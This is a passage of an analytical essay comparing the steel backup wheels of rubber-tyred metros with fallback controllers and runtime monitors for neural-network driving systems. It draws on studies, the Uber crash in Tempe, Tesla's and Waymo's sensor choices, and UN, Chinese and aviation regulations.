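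Both companies apparently intend to keep the arrangement. They extended their partnership in October 2026 to build driverless limousines, and *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that the plan still includes a Halos safety system. Herrtwich expects the filter to remain no matter how rarely it intervenes.

A later manager at NVIDIA who wanted to save computing power could drop the classical planner and keep emergency braking. To brake for a pedestrian, a car has to recognise the pedestrian, predict a collision and apply the brakes, but it does not have to plan a left turn across two lanes of traffic. NVIDIA could still sell the car in Europe without the planner, but the remaining classical software could stop the car but not drive it.

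## How steel wheels differ from fallback controllers

Mercedes and NVIDIA could remove the classical planner from the CLA with a software update, whereas Marseille would have to rebuild every switch before its trains could run without steel wheels. A steel wheel can also take over almost anywhere on the line, a wider range than any fallback controller can cover.

### Taking over

When a tyre goes flat, the car's weight alone lowers the steel wheel onto the rail. A sound tyre holds the wheel clear of the rail, so the wheel cannot take over needlessly. A faulty flat-tyre detector can stop a healthy train or leave a flat unreported, but it does not affect whether the steel wheel takes over.

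A fallback controller takes over only when a monitor switches control to it. The monitor can miss a failure or switch when nothing is wrong, and adjusting it to make one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives figures for both errors. It describes a monitor for a neural network that detects pedestrians and other objects for a car. The monitor is meant to catch silent failures, in which the network gives a wrong answer with no sign of trouble, by checking detections against written rules about how confident and consistent they should be. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. The rules did not cover the other two failures, which the study counts as a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, but the car would have been unprotected either way.

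The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. That uncertainty matters when real failures are rare. Suppose the network fails silently on one drive in 10,000, and treat each drive as one scenario. In a million drives, the monitor would catch about 94 failures and miss 6. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent, it would also interrupt about 36,000 drives unnecessarily. Even at 0.1 per cent, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every failure it caught.

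Engineers can instead choose an acceptable miss rate first and build the monitor around it, as in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025). This monitor learns from 50 example runs that became unsafe. During a new flight, it estimates what share of unsafe runs would look as harmless as the current one, and it raises an alarm unless that share is below the chosen limit. In tests on 500 runs, the measured miss rate stayed under the limit. The guarantee holds only while new flights resemble the examples. With 50 examples, this kind of method also cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

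A monitor can also work as designed and still miss a kind of failure it wasn't designed to detect. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fixed budget. They corrupted its high-level commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and road edges detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

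Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts whether the car can still complete its mission, and it raised the success rate to 73 per cent. In a smaller trial where a neural network gave the commands, success rose from 28 to 75 per cent. But in runs with no injected fault, the monitor rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. Those rejection rates appear to be averages of about six runs per setting, so the differences between settings may be due to chance.

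Engineers can make a fallback controller more like a steel wheel, which drops by itself, by making the hand-over the default. In Black-Box Simplex, the machine follows its stored plan unless the monitor approves a new one in time. In the pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a late command from the network put the fallback in charge. The fallback can therefore take over from a crashed network without the system diagnosing the crash, but the system still has to detect bad commands that arrive on time.

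A monitor can also switch to the fallback controller before anything has gone wrong, whereas gravity lowers the train onto its steel wheel only after the tyre has failed. That is soon enough for a train that drops a few centimetres, but an aircraft diving towards the ground needs its backup well before impact.

### Faults that disable both controllers

Two controllers protect a machine much better than one if they fail independently. If each is out of action 1 per cent of the time, both are out together for 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, of the time. Common-cause failures, which disable both at once, raise that figure.

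Reliability engineers often use a simple model in which a fraction *β* of each controller's failures also hits the other. If each fails with probability *p*, both are out with probability

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If *p* is 1 per cent and a tenth of failures are shared, the result is 0.1 + 0.0081, or about 0.11 per cent, which is eleven times the figure for independent controllers.

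| Assumption (illustrative) | Both controllers out |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | 0.010% |
| A tenth of failures shared | 0.108% |
| A tenth shared, and the fallback's separate failures halved | 0.104% |
| A twentieth of failures shared | 0.059% |

Once some failures are shared, making the fallback more reliable hardly helps. In the third row, removing half of the faults that affect only the fallback lowers the total by 4%, whereas halving the shared failures would lower it by nearly half.

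Sensors and perception software are the most likely source of shared failures. In one test in *Taming Silent Failures*, glare caused the network to miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, although the person was plainly visible before and after. At ten frames a second, a car doing 50 km/h would travel nearly 17 metres in that time. A conventional fallback that got its list of obstacles from the same network would not have braked for the pedestrian, however good its braking rule.

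In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues make the general argument that errors in learned perception pass into the explicit model of the surroundings that a conventional planner or monitor uses. They want perception software to report "unknown" in conditions it can't handle, so that downstream components don't treat a guess as a fact. They do not measure how often such errors cause a fallback to fail, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of *β* for a learned controller and a conventional one that share perception.

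A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, suggests how useful it can be for a backup to have its own sensors. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that a simple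 backup with its own sensors could have compensated for a bad error in a more capable system.

Steel wheels also share some causes of failure with the tyres. Both sit on the same bogie, and in the Marseille derailment the bogie with the burst tyre had already left the rails. But a nail that punctures a tyre doesn't damage the steel wheel beside it. To separate a car's backup from its main system to a similar degree, a manufacturer would have to pay for extra sensors and probably a second computer, which would raise the cost rule's *K*, the yearly cost of keeping the backup.

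### Where each backup can take over

The rails run beside the roll ways along the whole line, so a steel wheel can drop onto a rail wherever a tyre fails. A fallback controller, however, is safe only within its recoverable region, and a good learned controller can benefit from leaving that region.

On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car that can hold a sideways acceleration of *a* m/s² can travel at up to √(50*a*) m/s. A learned controller that can manage 8 m/s² can take the bend at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A cautious fallback that can manage only 4 m/s² has to stay below about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If the learned controller failed halfway round at 20 m/s, the fallback could not keep the car on the road.

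As in the braking example, a properly designed monitor would limit the car to the speed the fallback can handle, here 14 m/s. Each improvement in the network widens the gap between what it can do and what the monitor permits, which makes relaxing the monitor more tempting. We would expect companies to relax it, given Rasmussen's account of cost pressure, but no published case shows a company doing so.

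A fallback can be too weak for the situations it receives. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, 30 runs still failed with the improved monitor, and the fallback, which could only follow its lane and slow down, had taken over in all of them. In 24 of the 30, the car also breached the limits for safe driving, most often in dense traffic. The fallback also needed to take over early enough to act. With a look-ahead of one step, the monitor detected 97 per cent of the faults, but the car completed only 52 per cent of its missions. With a look-ahead of six steps, the monitor detected 78 per cent of the faults, but the car completed 73 per cent of its missions.

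Engineers can reply that a fallback only has to bring the machine to a safe stop, so it does not need to match the network everywhere. This makes the region much easier to calculate. But stopping is a worse outcome for a car than for a delivery robot. A Canadian proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, gives a lane, a hard shoulder and a parking space as examples of where an automated vehicle might stop. A car stopped in a motorway lane at night is still in danger, whereas a metro train with a flat tyre can continue to the next station.

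A team can rewrite a fallback controller to handle sharper bends and send the new version to every car, but a metro operator cannot easily strengthen a train's steel wheels after delivery.

### Replacing software and sensors

That same ease of change weakens the protection that routine work gives a conventional program. In the cost rule, *S* is the cost of getting the backup's routine work done another way. For steel wheels on a working line, *S* includes the cost of new track, while for a conventional program it may be little more than the cost of a training run and an update.

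Tesla has shown how fast a neural network can replace hand-written driving code. In early 2024 it began sending customers version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. According to the release notes, a single neural network now drove the car on city streets, replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Older software still handled motorways until updates in late 2024 replaced it with a network there too. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Later that year, its head of AI software was still defending the use of a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands.

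Tesla's hand-written code was the primary controller, not a backup, when the company replaced it with a neural network. Tesla could have kept the old planner as a fallback, as NVIDIA did with its classical system, but has not announced doing so. It publishes too little about its software to show whether some conventional code still checks the network's commands.

Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors are closer to the steel wheels, because they did routine work and also gave the cars a second way to measure distances. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its North American Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and to its larger cars the next year. At first, the cars without radar had a lower top speed for automatic steering and kept a longer distance from the car ahead. In October 2022 Tesla began leaving out the ultrasonic sensors, which measure distances during parking. Buyers went without some parking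 functions for months, until camera-based versions were ready.

The sensors did routine work, and removing them interrupted it. Tesla removed them anyway because it could tolerate the interruption, which mostly affected buyers. Tesla also stopped using the radar in many cars that already had one, which no metro could do as quickly with its steel wheels.

Tesla had an engineering argument for removing radar. Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, said in 2021 that radar sometimes mistook bridges for obstacles and made cars brake without cause, and that the cameras had become good enough to do better alone. If so, the radar was doing harm on ordinary days, and that harm belongs in *K*. The objection is that a sensor can be worse than a camera on average and still work in fog when the camera doesn't.

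Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) takes that side of the dispute. Waymo runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar, and it concludes from its mileage that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale. It has driven far more miles without a driver than Tesla has, but it has not run a comparable camera-only fleet, so its mileage does not show how such a fleet would perform.

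### Waymo's learned checker

Waymo has also been moving from many specialised programs to a few large learned models, and it criticises the older approach for relying on "brittle human priors", assumptions that engineers wrote in by hand. But it rejects using a single network to go straight from camera images to steering. A separate onboard validation layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement non-negotiable for driverless cars.

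The validation layer is itself partly learned. Waymo describes it as an AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI, although the limits it enforces are fixed. Waymo has therefore kept the checking step but replaced much of the conventional method for doing it.

There is a good case for a learned checker, because it may recognise a dangerous path that breaks no written rule. Hand-written rules miss whatever their authors did not think of, such as the two undetected failures in *Taming Silent Failures*. But two networks that learn from the same recordings may miss the same dangers, which would raise *β*. In its description, Waymo calls its layer independent but does not say whether the layer has its own perception or training data, or what drives the car after a rejection.

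### What the rules require

The law requires lifeboats on ships and generators at nuclear power stations, so it could also require a conventional fallback in cars. The most important new rules come from the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations, which approved two parallel texts on automated driving in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law. The other is draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General circulated the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. About eight weeks of that period remained at the start of December 2026.

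The texts set a goal and leave the design to the manufacturer. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. In minutes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely less on pass-fail tests than on this oversight and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Safety is judged against the standard of a competent and careful human driver.

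AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, adds that a car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a safe stop, if a person fails to take over when asked. Manufacturers must also explain how the system responds to failures. An amendment proposed shortly before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), names fallback operation, duplicate equipment, different kinds of system and withdrawal of the automated function as possible responses. A manufacturer could apparently satisfy all this with a second neural network, provided its safety case was convincing.

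China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, sets a similar requirement. From July 2027, new models that rely on a person to take over must be able to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if that person does not respond, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States has no binding equivalent. Its road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the global text in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which notes that a country can decline to adopt it.

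The UN rules may still change. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to work out why such a system acted as it did. But the group's terms of reference (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs) require its proposals to be technology-neutral, so a rule favouring hand-written code is unlikely.

Rules on updates may do more than rules on fallbacks to keep a conventional fallback in place. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises UN advice that an AI update should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. If regulators apply this strictly, replacing a certified fallback becomes slower and more expensive, and *S* rises. The Netherlands has instead proposed certifying how a company manages its AI,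 so that each new model would not need fresh approval.

Aviation has a standard for this architecture, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International revised in 2021. It sets out how to keep an aircraft safe when one of its functions is too complex to verify by the usual methods. A monitor watches that function and hands over to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a limit. Both the monitor and the recovery function need evidence of reliability in proportion to the danger. That evidence is much easier to produce for conventional software, but the standard does not forbid a learned recovery function that meets the same requirements. The standard is voluntary unless an aviation authority or a contract requires it.

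The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and that EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to particular branches of aviation. In a paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs safely within a declared range of conditions, including robustness tests and controls on training data. The agency's longer *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which preceded the proposal, presents a monitor with a traditional backup as one way to reduce the risk that remains after such tests, but does not generally require one.

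None of these rules is known to require a fallback without machine learning. They protect the ability to stop or recover safely, but owners may change the part that provides it.

### Giving a fallback controller regular work

If neither physics nor law requires a fallback controller to do routine work, its owner could assign it some. The fallback might drive each car for a few minutes a week, or handle one easy stretch of each journey. This idea follows from the comparison with steel wheels and from the advice of Amazon's Jacob Gabrielson to run essential fallbacks as often as possible. It does not come from the research on Simplex, whose designers generally want the fallback to act as rarely as possible.

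To estimate roughly how many failures scheduled turns might prevent, suppose 10,000 cars need their fallbacks a total of 1,000 times a year, and each fallback develops a hidden fault once in ten years, like the imaginary part in the earlier table. With only a yearly check, the fallbacks would fail in 50 of the 1,000 emergencies. If easy weekly driving also revealed half of the faults, they would fail in about 26, so the turns would prevent about 24 failures a year.

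Those turns, 520,000 a year across the fleet, carry risks of their own. If more than one in about 21,000 led to an accident as serious as the ones they were meant to prevent, the fleet would be worse off. A fallback that drives more crudely than the network might not stay below that rate in city traffic, though it probably could on a quiet road.

Each turn also requires two hand-overs. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable if engineers handle the switching badly, and they mention blending the two commands as one remedy. Hand-overs are easier to manage at a planned time and place than in an emergency, but that also makes them less like emergency hand-overs.

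Passengers would also notice the difference. If the fallback drove at half speed for 1 per cent of the distance, journeys would take 1 per cent longer. That is a small delay for a taxi company, but a company that advertises smooth driving may not want its customers to experience the fallback's cruder driving every week.

The fallback can instead compute commands throughout the journey without carrying them out, while a computer raises an alarm if the fallback stops responding or produces an absurd command. This requires only processing power and puts nobody at risk. However, it does not test whether the fallback can move the brakes and steering, and two controllers with different driving styles will often produce different commands when neither is at fault.

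Scheduled turns would help keep the fallback working but would do less to prevent its removal. The network can drive those stretches too, usually better, so *S* is close to zero or even negative. A manager looking for savings could cancel the turns and then delete the fallback, and every car would still complete its journey. To make the work hard to cancel, a regulator would have to require the turns, as nuclear regulators require generator tests. Otherwise, the designers would have to reserve a necessary job for the fallback, such as moving the car out of its parking space at the start of every trip, though the manufacturer could still train a network to do that.
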